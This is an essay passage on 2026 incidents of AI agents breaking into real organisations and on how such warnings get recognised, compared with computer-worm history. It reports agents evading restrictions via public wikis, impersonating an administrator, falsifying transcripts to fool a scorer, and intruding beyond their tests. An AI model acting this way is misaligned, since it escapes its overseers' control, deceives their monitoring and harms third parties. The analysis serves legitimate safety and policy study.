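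OpenAI's explanation shows how much disclosure depends on the way a company classifies an event. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident because outsiders' systems were affected, and disclosed it within a day of making the connection. It treated the wiki posts as model misalignment similar to behaviour it had described before. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* also reports the company's point that there is no clear industry standard for reporting unexpected AI behaviour. Companies have long experience of reporting break-ins, but an agent that evades its restrictions without breaking into anything fits no established category.

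### How long people took to find out

The delays below run from the first day of each event, where that date is public.

| Case | Date of event | Who noticed | Delay until the developer knew | Delay until others were told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 9 days | Hugging Face learned the source after 9 days, the public after 10 |
| Anthropic's three break-ins | Earliest in April | Anthropic, in old logs | At least 84 days for the earliest | Affected organisations at least 88 days, public at least 91 |
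| Website in Irregular's test | No date given | Irregular | OpenAI heard on 29 July | Public 6 days after OpenAI heard |
| AISI's tests | 25–28 July | AISI's security monitoring | AISI up to 3 days, OpenAI up to 9 | Public up to 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in old logs | About 55 days | Government 84 days, public 97 |
| German wiki | Before September | OpenAI, then outside researchers | No date given | Public weeks after OpenAI knew, through outsiders |

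No row in the table shows a developer's own monitoring clearly catching the outbreak as it happened. A victim was the first to notice one case. Searches of old logs found two others, which affected four organisations in total, and outside testers found two more. The wiki case is harder to classify, because OpenAI knew about it before the researchers did but left them to make it public.

Companies can be slow to discover an incident or slow to disclose it, and the two delays need different remedies. Anthropic took at least twelve weeks to discover its earliest case, then began telling the affected organisations within three days, so better monitoring would have removed nearly all of the delay. OpenAI took about 55 days to discover the Medicare portal incident and a further 29 to disclose it, so better monitoring would have removed only about two-thirds of the delay. In the wiki case, better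 monitoring would not have shortened the weeks of silence.

Developers also can't count on victims to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face, a technology company, spotted its intruders within days, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. By 30 July, Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

### Why the known cases are a lower bound

Anthropic's search covered cybersecurity tests, which was a sensible place to start, but a search limited to such tests would have missed the Medicare agent, which was looking up spending figures. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to search and to publish what they found. A developer that did neither would add no incidents to the table, however its agents behaved.

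Anyone could have seen the wiki's 17,000 posts, though the website was nearly dead. Once people knew what to look for, they found more. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six sets of investigators identified over ten further websites that agents had used to communicate against their restrictions. Outsiders could find these messages because they were on public pages, but have no comparable way to find messages that agents leave inside a company's own systems.

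Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command from the real one. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and aimed at the automated scorer. But a person searching old transcripts reads the same records, so the method that found the Anthropic and Medicare cases would work less well on agents that routinely falsified their transcripts.

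Recent months also look quieter than they were, because disclosure takes time. Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, keeps a public ledger of harmful actions by agents that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 incidents by 30 October, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days. That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out incidents that have not yet been disclosed, including the slowest. With the same delay as the Medicare incident, a break-in by an agent on 1 September 2026 would become public on 7 December.

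For the same reason, the run of announcements from July to September is weak evidence of whether agents had begun behaving worse. Many of the events were older, and people found them in those months because that was when they looked. More incidents have been reported since. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, mentions an agent that got into a research organisation's non-public data and another that altered a third party's database.

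Even the disclosed cases often lack details that researchers need to reproduce the failure. In Manifold's ledger, fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12% gave the exact model and version.

The late discoveries also mean that lead time should be measured from an earlier date. Claude was inside a real organisation's systems in April, at least ten weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, which in July had looked like the first case. Anthropic could have used those weeks to study its own case if it had known about it. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour and may find an even earlier case.

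## How an incident comes to be accepted or dismissed as a warning

By the autumn of 2026 hardly anyone disputed that AI agents had broken into real organisations, but people disagreed about what the break-ins meant. Some took them as early evidence that developers were losing control of their systems. Others attributed them to badly run tests, software faults or advertising. The third of the six steps succeeds only if decision-makers accept something close to the first view.

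### Gwern's case against warning shots

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened to kill users or report them to the police, though it could do neither. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recalls that Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, treated the behaviour as an easily patched bug. Other people set Sydney's outbursts to music, and in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

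Gwern uses the episode to argue that there will be no warning shots, because a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People call an event a warning shot only if nothing terrible happened, since otherwise they call it a disaster, and anyone who wants to can then deny that anything terrible was going to happen. People who promise to worry about AI deception after a warning shot are therefore not committing to be convinced by any particular event, because they also decide what counts as a warning shot.

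Early misbehaviour also tends to look silly, because it comes from weak systems. Gwern compares it to a small child who coldly threatens to kill you. Adults laugh because nearly every such child grows up to be decent, but parents with reason to doubt this about their own child would find the threat chilling. Similarly, whether people find Sydney's threats funny depends on what they expect of later models, and the threats themselves provide little evidence about that.

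This fits Sydney better than it fits the agents of July 2026, which were competent enough that their victim called in the police. But the reasoning is still circular. A sceptic can avoid this by naming in advance an event that would change their mind, but Gwern points out that people who ask for "a real warning shot" rarely say what it would be.

### Rival explanations and prior understanding

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks an event can work as a warning only for people who already know what it would mean. She imagines several thousand people dying after an AI that runs the machines in intensive care units decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients were dead.

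The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update. One victim's family suspects murder. Commentators complain about the state of the nation's medical technology. By the time investigators find the true cause, most people have settled on another one or lost interest, and some of those who accept it start arguing about whether the patients should have been kept alive. The next such event is less frightening because people have heard of something like it before.

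Hugging Face's first announcement of the July break-in blamed an autonomous AI agent, and OpenAI came forward five days later, so no other explanation had time to take hold. The cause would be harder to identify in a hospital case, since intensive care patients often die anyway and each hospital would begin by investigating its own deaths.

Elmore argues that what people get out of a warning is proportional to the work done beforehand. Her evidence is mostly her own experience. She knew that many linguists expected a machine to need hand-built grammatical rules before it could talk like a person. When ChatGPT managed without them, she concluded that far fewer obstacles to superintelligence remained than she had thought, and within months she had left her job to campaign.

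Congressman Greg Casar is a second example. In the week OpenAI announced the break-in, he called for mandatory safety testing and disclosure. According to thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Casar was already worried about human extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and this prepared him to respond as he did.

But sceptics are prepared too. Someone who has spent years watching AI companies exaggerate will recognise another exaggeration as quickly as Elmore recognised a danger. Her argument explains why people react strongly to an event, but the strength of a reaction doesn't show whether it is correct.

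### How people read near misses

Business researchers have tested Gwern's suspicion that people find narrow escapes reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the one who failed.

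In a second set of experiments, participants decided day by day how to operate a vehicle that might damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same failure data, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices and felt safer, although its members had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that the memory of coming through a near miss unharmed changes how dangerous the hazard feels more than it changes anyone's estimate of how likely the hazard is. Two people given the same figures can therefore react differently because they remember different near misses, which makes complacency harder to correct with statistics.

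How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they describe it to themselves. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took fewer precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, because the escape seemed to show that the system could cope. They took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, because the harm that nearly followed stayed in their minds.

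It is less clear whether an alarming near miss makes people more careful than they would have been without one. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, a column for workplace safety professionals, reads the same research as showing that an alarming near miss only prevents the false reassurance, so that people who hear about one take about as many precautions as people who hear of none. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) found a similar pattern with a hurricane threat. Participants who had heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those who had heard of none or of one with visible damage.

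Expertise doesn't seem to do much to stop people becoming less cautious after near misses. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that in a 2011 study by the same three researchers, both professional risk experts and members of the public did so.

Most of these experiments use hypothetical decisions, and real behaviour can differ. Dillon cites an earlier study of two hurricanes in 1996. South Carolina residents had evacuated for Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. The researchers found that this unnecessary evacuation had only a minor effect on who left for Fran later that year.

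Taking some comfort from a near miss can also be reasonable. Suppose $r$ is the share of tests in which an AI agent breaks out, and $h$ is the chance that a breakout ends in disaster. Then

$$\text{chance of disaster per test} = r \times h$$

A harmless breakout raises people's estimate of $r$, the chance that a test leads to a breakout, and lowers their estimate of $h$, the chance that a breakout leads to disaster. Suppose people's initial expectations are equivalent to having seen one breakout in 100 tests and one disaster in 10 breakouts, which puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 per test. If they then run ten more tests and get one harmless breakout, their estimate of $r$ rises to 2 in 110 and their estimate of $h$ falls to 1 in 11, so the estimated chance of disaster rises to about 1 in 600 per test. The rise in $r$ outweighs the fall in $h$ because they had thought breakouts were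 rare.

A hurricane near miss is different because people already know how often hurricanes come, so a harmless one mainly changes the estimate of $h$. AI breakouts could also become so common that another one surprises nobody, and 20 more harmless ones would then lower the estimate of $h$ from 1 in 11 to 1 in 31. That reasoning would be sound if every breakout involved the same kind of system, but each new model may be better at causing harm than the models in the earlier harmless breakouts.

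### Normalisation of deviance

Organisations can come to dismiss warnings gradually, through their formal procedures. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would never damage the rings, but a ring came back eroded from the second flight, in 1981. They investigated, worked out that a ring could survive more erosion than they had seen, and judged the risk acceptable. When later flights came back with worse damage, they repeated the analysis and accepted more erosion. Vaughan found that the people involved were mostly following the rules, and that each decision looked sensible compared with the one before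 it.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the forecast cold. Their managers overruled them. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* reports that Allan McDonald of Thiokol refused to sign the launch approval, so his boss signed instead. The article adds that NASA managers may have understood the problem in numbers without grasping the danger to the astronauts, which resembles Dillon and Tinsley's distinction between calculated and felt risk.

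Earlier shuttle flights contained a warning that cold could lead to O-ring damage, but people could see the pattern only if they included the flights without damage. The presidential commission on the accident found O-ring damage on only three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. *Challenger* launched in much colder weather than any previous shuttle, so the earlier successes were weak evidence that it would be safe.

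OpenAI's habit of treating each early sign of trouble as a local problem looks broadly similar to NASA's handling of the erosion. However, NASA's engineers had studied the erosion for years and formally accepted it, whereas OpenAI's incident leaders, according to the company, did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI's case is closer to a failure to pass information upwards, which should be easier to fix.

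NASA's record suggests that organisations can get better at recognising warnings. Peter Madsen, a business professor, examined in-flight anomalies from two decades of uncrewed NASA missions. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) reports that near misses were more likely to be reported when the agency put safety ahead of other goals. A company under pressure to release a model would presumably report fewer near misses, and might take the lack of reports as good news.

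### When events change policy

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that whether an event changes policy depends on three things that develop largely separately: the problems officials notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood. Policy changes when someone brings all three together during a brief opening, which he called a policy window. Advocates therefore need a proposal ready, because the window may close before they can write one.

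Kingdon also found that a disaster rarely moves an issue up the agenda by itself. It has to reinforce an existing worry, or come with similar events that make it look like part of a pattern. People can dismiss a single break-in by an AI agent as a fluke, so the disclosures that followed the Hugging Face case may have mattered as much as the case itself.

Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden and fairly rare, and which the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. They cause harm or are a sign of greater harm to come, and the harm is concentrated in a particular place or group. In *After Disaster* (1997), he compared several kinds of event and found that the policy response depended heavily on who was already organised. After each earthquake, a community of scientists and engineers pressed for better preparation. No comparable group existed for hurricanes,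 and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) collects events that activists used to argue for rules on other technologies. In a selection of these events, the response was only loosely related to the harm.

| Event | Harm | Relevance to the risk at issue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | Reinforced regulation that was already tightening |
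| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Significant regionally | High | The Montreal Protocol of 1987 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, 1989 | Significant locally | High | The US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Low | With mad cow disease, contributed to European opposition to genetically modified crops |
| COVID-19, if it came from a laboratory | Millions of deaths | Unclear | No significant change in policy on virus research by 2023 |

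AI Impacts is more confident about some of these cases than others. It looked for events that people had used as warnings, so its list can't show how often events fail to become warnings. The list does show that deaths are neither necessary nor sufficient for an event to become one. The *Exxon Valdez* spill also fits Kingdon's account well, since Congress had been arguing over oil-spill bills for more than a decade before it.

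The proposals already available when a warning comes also affect the direction of the response. In 1945 the American science administrator Vannevar Bush proposed a national science foundation with an initial budget of $33.5 million, but it received $3.5 million in its first full year. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and by 1959 the foundation's budget was three times what it had been before the launch. Americans responded to that warning by speeding up. A government could likewise respond to an AI break-in by speeding up AI development if it saw the incident mainly as proof of how powerful such systems are.

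### What the 2026 incidents are evidence of

Even people who call the July break-in a warning shot disagree about what lesson to draw from it. In an Associated Press story carried by WTOP, Nate Soares said people should take it as a warning "to not make them smarter". OpenAI later used the same term without endorsing that conclusion. Zahra Timsah, who runs an AI governance company, thought the lesson was that developers need containment in place before a system runs.

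One competing explanation is that the tests were badly set up. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, and critics quoted in the story argued that the result shouldn't have been very surprising. Anthropic also regards its cases as mainly operational failures, but a mistake about internet access doesn't explain what Claude did with that access. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the company was real, while another Anthropic model stopped. Both runs had the misconfiguration, so the difference must lie in the models or in how each run developed. Nor can a badly set up hacking test explain why an agent got around the Medicare portal's blocks, since that agent wasn't taking one.

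John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, was calmer. He told the Associated Press that people have been creating cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let language models attack also help defenders. Both points are true, but they concern how much harm AI hacking will do on balance and don't explain why agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

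Treating the incidents as ordinary software failure has a similar limit. Fixing a bug normally ends the problem. In early July, OpenAI's responders fixed the flaws they knew about, but within days agents had found new ways to communicate. The investigators also found agents faking parts of their own records to get past a scorer. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes agents on the German wiki impersonating an administrator by registering a nearly identical username with one Cyrillic letter. People can reasonably call all of this software failure, but the usual remedy of patching each fault as it appears would not be enough.

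Glyn Moody, who wrote that article, objects to the word "rogue" as unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. He doesn't dismiss the incidents, and he quotes the investigators at length. Their findings partly support his objection, because "rogue" suggests a rebellion, and the agents were trying to satisfy an automated scorer and had not developed a grand aim of their own.

Thickstun also suspected that OpenAI was promoting itself. He noted that the company needs to raise money and has always described its models as dangerous, which investors take to mean powerful. That motive could well have influenced the wording of an announcement that called the episode "unprecedented". But it doesn't explain the attack itself, which Hugging Face reported before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Techdirt also quotes the investigators as saying they took no payment from OpenAI.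 And a company looking for publicity would hardly have kept quiet about the wiki, apparently for months, until outsiders exposed it.

The loss-of-control reading is the best supported, if people interpret it narrowly. OpenAI did not know what hundreds of its agents were doing, had not authorised it, and did not stop the attack while it was under way. Those facts justify work on monitoring and containment, but they do not establish that the agents wanted power or would have resisted a determined effort to shut them down. Soares's conclusion that nobody should build smarter systems also depends on premises about what those systems would be like. He had accepted those premises long before July, and the break-in is only modest evidence for them.

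The narrow reading of an incident is enough for defensive research. A security team and a researcher who fears extinction can both want a detector for agents that falsify their records, even if they agree on little else.

### Public opinion and legislators

The American pollster David Shor found, in figures reproduced by thezvi, that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. About 80% expected it to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. Large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action, even when the question mentioned the risk from China. In a separate national poll, nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development.

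These figures are better evidence of what people thought after the incidents than of whether the incidents changed their minds, because a single reading of 64% can't show a trend. Many people will also agree that AI "could" be a threat without worrying much about it. The poll doesn't separate fear of agents that escape their tests from fear of unemployment, which more voters shared.

Shor's figures on attention are more useful because they track a change. He reported that the importance voters attach to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year, but AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, roughly level with crime. Thezvi links the rise to the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose warning about AI spread widely online. If that is right, one person explaining the danger may have raised public attention faster than the break-in did, though his audience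 had already heard about the break-in. That would fit Elmore's emphasis on understanding and Kingdon's point that events have their effect in combination.

Legislators seem to have moved further than the public. Soares told New York magazine's *Intelligencer* that he used to fight for lawmakers' attention. When he went to Washington in September to meet one representative, about six members of Congress came with questions such as "How much time do we have?" A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI, with witnesses including the president of METR and Daniel Kokotajlo. One observer wrote that the senators already knew the details of several incidents, rejected the idea that these were mere industrial accidents, and agreed that developers should face stricter liability and new legislation. One senator asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to build their own successors.

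That account comes from a sympathetic spectator, and senators who attend a hearing on rogue AI are probably more worried than those who stay away. Still, several of the conditions that Kingdon and Birkland describe were present by then. There had been a run of similar events, and organised groups were pressing for action with proposals ready. The proposals differed, though. Soares wanted an international agreement not to build smarter systems, while Casar wanted mandatory testing, disclosure of incidents and international cooperation. Lawmakers could adopt most of Casar's list without accepting Soares's view of the danger, and the disclosure rule would give researchers outside the companies more incidents to study.

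## What computer worms and breaches did for cybersecurity

After people accept an outbreak as a warning, somebody still has to pay for research, turn the results into a defence and deploy it. Computer security has gone through this many times since 1988. Its best-known outbreaks were worms, which are programs that copy themselves across a network. Few people who dealt with worms doubted that the danger was real. Analysts usually worked out within days how each worm spread, but protecting everyone else's computers took far longer, sometimes more than a decade.

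### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers and mostly served researchers. Copies piled up on each infected machine until it slowed down or stopped. *Computer Security* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the US General Accounting Office, credits university computer scientists with most of the repair work. They had removed the worm from most sites by the evening of 4 November.

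The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is poorly supported. It reportedly came from an estimate that 10% of the computers at MIT were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole Internet. Other sites had different shares of vulnerable machines, and a Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected. The same researcher put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. No organisation was responsible for counting infections, so nobody established the size of the outbreak, although its cause was fully understood.

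The worm destroyed no files, but experts cited by GAO said a slightly different version could have erased them, or stayed hidden for weeks while it changed data.

The quickest lasting result was the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, set up by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had built the Internet's predecessor. Communications of the ACM dates this to 14 November, 12 days after the worm, and GAO also gives mid-November. But Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who helped to analyse the worm, writes in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that DARPA acted only after another break-in on 29 November. Since two sources give mid-November, the later break-in may have hastened the public launch without prompting the decision. DARPA (1988) announced the team on 13 December, so on either account it was set up within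 six weeks of the outbreak.

CERT began with a coordination centre of five people and a list of more than 100 specialists who had agreed to help in an emergency. It could recommend measures but not order them. GAO wanted a stronger body, made up of government agencies, to set security policy for the whole Internet, including a policy on fixing software flaws. The White House science office did not intend to follow this advice, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". CERT itself eventually grew to 250 staff and a budget of $70 million, and others copied its model until there were 313 such teams in 68 countries.

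So the worm gave the Internet a lasting way to respond to attacks. It did not make anyone responsible for preventing them.

### One flaw and its whole class

Spafford (1989) explains in *The Internet Worm* how the Morris worm got into some machines through fingerd, a program that answered requests for information about a computer's users. Fingerd set aside a fixed block of memory, called a buffer, for each request, then read the request with a standard routine that never checked whether the text would fit. The worm sent 536 bytes, more than the buffer could hold. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory and overwrote the address of the instruction the computer would run next. The new address pointed back into the worm's own message, so the computer ran the instructions there.

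This kind of flaw is called a buffer overflow. By late on 3 November, programmers at Berkeley had posted a patch for fingerd, which fixed one instance of the flaw. The wider class included every program that reads input without checking its length, and Spafford pointed out that a family of standard routines made the same mistake easy. Some people looked for other instances after the worm and found them. But Spafford expected programmers to keep using the routines and to create new holes as the memory of the worm faded.

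In his 2003 retrospective, Spafford traced more than a quarter of reported flaws to buffer overflows, at a time when people were reporting 20 to 30 serious flaws in widely used software every week. That makes roughly 260 to 390 new overflows a year, at a minimum. Programmers could have patched each one promptly and still had just as many to patch the following year. Spafford complained that computer scientists kept treating each problem as unique and inventing a special solution for it.

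### The worms of 2001 to 2003

On 19 July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers through a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server software. Nimda followed in September and spread by email as well as through web servers. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's founder, sent all its employees a memo that made "Trustworthy Computing" the company's highest priority. He told them to choose fixing security problems over adding features when they had to pick between the two. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full.

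It is hard to say how much of this the worms caused. Reuters' *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002) quotes a spokesman who denied that the memo was a response to any particular incident. But Gates cited the previous year's "highly publicized computer viruses" and the September terrorist attacks as reminders of how much infrastructure security matters. Customers had been complaining too. *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002) quotes an industry analyst who said that Microsoft had for years patched whichever product was in trouble without changing the basic design that exposed it.

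Acting on the memo took substantial development time. According to USENIX's *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a slide that cites the *New York Times*, 7,000 Microsoft programmers were to stop development in February for security training. If they all stopped for the whole month, Microsoft gave up nearly 600 programmer-years of development. Outsiders still had reason to be sceptical, because they couldn't easily check the results. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) pointed out that anyone can measure a program's speed or count its features, but it is hard to tell whether one program is more secure than another.

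A year after the memo, on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software, again through a buffer overflow. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated its speed from the traffic that reached several monitored networks. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Slammer reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes and infected at least 75,000. It carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic caused flight cancellations and put cash machines out of action.

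The doubling time shows why a response that was fast enough for one worm was useless against the next. To grow from one machine to 75,000, a worm has to double about 16.2 times:

$$\log_2 75{,}000 \approx 16.2$$

Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes, so 16 doublings would have taken it about 10 hours. At Slammer's initial rate they would take about 2 minutes and 20 seconds, although Slammer slowed down as it clogged networks. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected nearly every machine it could. Code Red would have doubled fewer than two times in an hour. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms as fast as Slammer would have to work automatically.

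Before Slammer arrived, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) had warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* that attackers could rapidly take control of vast numbers of machines. They analysed earlier worms and described one that might reach most of its targets in under 15 minutes. Bradner (2003) remarked that even this turned out to be too conservative. Research on the earlier outbreaks had therefore produced a useful forecast, but defenders had not acted on it in time.

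Microsoft had also published a patch for Slammer's flaw six months earlier, and had not installed it on all of its own machines.

In another outbreak, most administrators who had ignored the announcement of security flaws also ignored the worm that exploited them. For *Security Holes . . . Who Cares?*, Rescorla (2003) repeatedly checked a sample of servers after flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, were announced in July 2002. Two weeks later, more than two-thirds were still vulnerable. Rescorla (2004) recalled that patching had stalled at about 60% of servers from day 25 until the release of the worm, called Slapper, on day 45. Posting as ekr, he reported in *Due Diligence?* that a third of the servers were still vulnerable two weeks after the worm was announced. The worm had therefore cut the vulnerable share from about 40% to about 33%.

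In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through another buffer overflow in Windows, less than four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw. In August 2004 Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP. It turned on a firewall by default, so that a worm on the network could no longer reach most of the programs it might attack. Microsoft had also rebuilt much of Windows with checks that stop a program when an overflow has damaged the memory next to its buffer. These measures addressed a whole class of flaws, including many that nobody had found yet.

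The Morris worm demonstrated a buffer overflow to everyone on the Internet almost 16 years before a check for such overflows became standard on ordinary home computers. Research took up part of that time, but researchers published a practical check, called StackGuard, in 1998, more than six years before a similar one became standard.

### WannaCry

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom for them, began spreading on 12 May 2017. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced hospitals in England to cancel appointments. It spread using a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed to exploit a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published the tool in April.

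Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw on 14 March, 59 days before the outbreak. For the last four weeks before the outbreak, defenders could also see that criminals had a working attack. Most of the infected computers ran a version of Windows that the March patch covered, but their owners hadn't installed it.

GAO had described the same failure in 1989. In late 1988, intruders got into several research sites through a flaw in a file transfer program that Berkeley had patched in October. One site, Mitre, had patched many of its computers but not the one the intruders found. Another, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was still waiting for a manufacturer to supply a patch. Administrators told GAO that they often did the job part-time, that updates could contain errors of their own, and that installing them could be expensive. All of this still applied in 2017, and hospitals also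 had medical equipment that they couldn't easily take out of service.

WannaCry might have been much worse if Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, had not noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address. When he registered the address, the worm stopped spreading. But 46 days after the outbreak began, a more destructive attack called NotPetya spread partly through the same flaw, even though the patch was more than three months old and WannaCry had been front-page news around the world.

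The flaw was another buffer overflow, in a part of Windows where the protections of 2004 did not stop it. Even a fix aimed at this whole class of flaw had therefore covered only some cases.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, after Russian intelligence had broken into several US agencies through software from the company SolarWinds, President Biden ordered that a Cyber Safety Review Board be set up. It was meant to investigate major breaches the way accident investigators investigate plane crashes. Its members, who came from government and private companies, started work in February 2022 but could not compel anyone to give them evidence.

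The board published three reports in under three years. The order had told it to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, but the board never published a review of it. Its most pointed report, in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had read US officials' email through Microsoft's online service. The board found that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also concluded that the company had drifted away from Gates's 2002 memo.

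In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees, while the board was investigating a large Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies. CERT had no more authority than the board, but by then it had survived for 36 years. It probably lasted partly because it was based at a university and did work that many organisations wanted, whereas a single department could dismiss the whole board.

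### What the four cases have in common

| | Morris worm | Worms of 2001–2003 | WannaCry | Review board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people learned | The Internet needed somewhere to report attacks, and unchecked input was dangerous | Windows needed a safer design, and worms could outrun people | A patch protects only the machines that have it | Breaches can come from a company's priorities as well as its code |
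| Who paid | Infected sites for the clean-up, DARPA for CERT | Victims for the damage, Microsoft for the redesign | Victims | Mostly the US government |
| Instance or class | Patches fixed instances | Service Pack 2 fixed much of a class | The patch fixed an instance | The board looked for causes shared by many breaches |
| How long it took | One day for the first patches, under six weeks for CERT | Three years from Code Red to Service Pack 2 | The patch came 59 days before the outbreak | Nine months from the order to the start of work |
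| Whether it lasted | CERT did, but new overflows kept appearing | The protections did, but Microsoft's priorities slipped | NotPetya used the flaw 46 days later | No |

In these cases people fixed individual security flaws in days or weeks, but needed years to fix a whole class of flaws. Fixing one flaw takes little work, and the fix has clearly succeeded when the attack stops working. Fixing a class means changing how thousands of programmers work to prevent attacks that nobody has seen, and nobody can identify which attacks the change prevented.

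The people who suffered the damage also usually could not have prevented it. Officials at one computer manufacturer told GAO that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars, while customers bore the damage from an infection. In his memo, Gates made a commercial case for change, arguing that customers would not use Microsoft's new products if they did not trust them. This suggests the worms mattered, since they had helped damage that trust, but a company with this motive has less reason to keep improving security once customers stop worrying.

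All four cases are famous and may not be typical. Companies also fix many classes of flaw without waiting for a disaster, and those successes attract little attention.

### Where the comparison with AI fails and where it holds

The main difference is that worms did not grow more capable by themselves. A copy of Slammer on a forgotten server was no more dangerous in 2010 than in 2003. People wrote better worms, but the basic technique changed so slowly that a defence that arrived 16 years late was still useful. AI developers release more capable models every few months, so after a similar delay, a defence designed for the agents of 2026 would face the systems of the 2040s. Whether defences would be adequate therefore depends on how these delays compare with the lead time.

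Attackers and defenders also had similar abilities. Groups at Berkeley and MIT had reconstructed the Morris worm's source code by the morning of 4 November, a day and a half after its release, and could then read what it would do. Researchers can't yet read a neural network in that way. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed other AI agents to get through the transcripts. People wrote the worms, and no worm could work out what the defenders were doing and change its behaviour in response.

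When a defence against worms failed, people could disconnect the infected machines, clean them and put them back. The success of these repairs depended partly on luck. The intruders of late 1988 left hidden ways back into computers, which still worked after administrators had closed the original hole. Moore and colleagues warned that if Slammer had gone quiet after 10 minutes, it could have lain dormant on more than 75,000 machines, many of which nobody would have identified. An AI system that set up the covert presence Cotra expects would be at least as hard to remove, and it could also respond to attempts to remove it.

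AI has an advantage over earlier computer security because a few companies run most of the strongest models on their own servers. Each company can add a monitor or withdraw a model for all its users at once, without having to persuade thousands of part-time administrators to install anything. Open-weight models lack this advantage because anyone can download and run them, and their developers have no more control over old copies than Microsoft had over unpatched computers in 2017.

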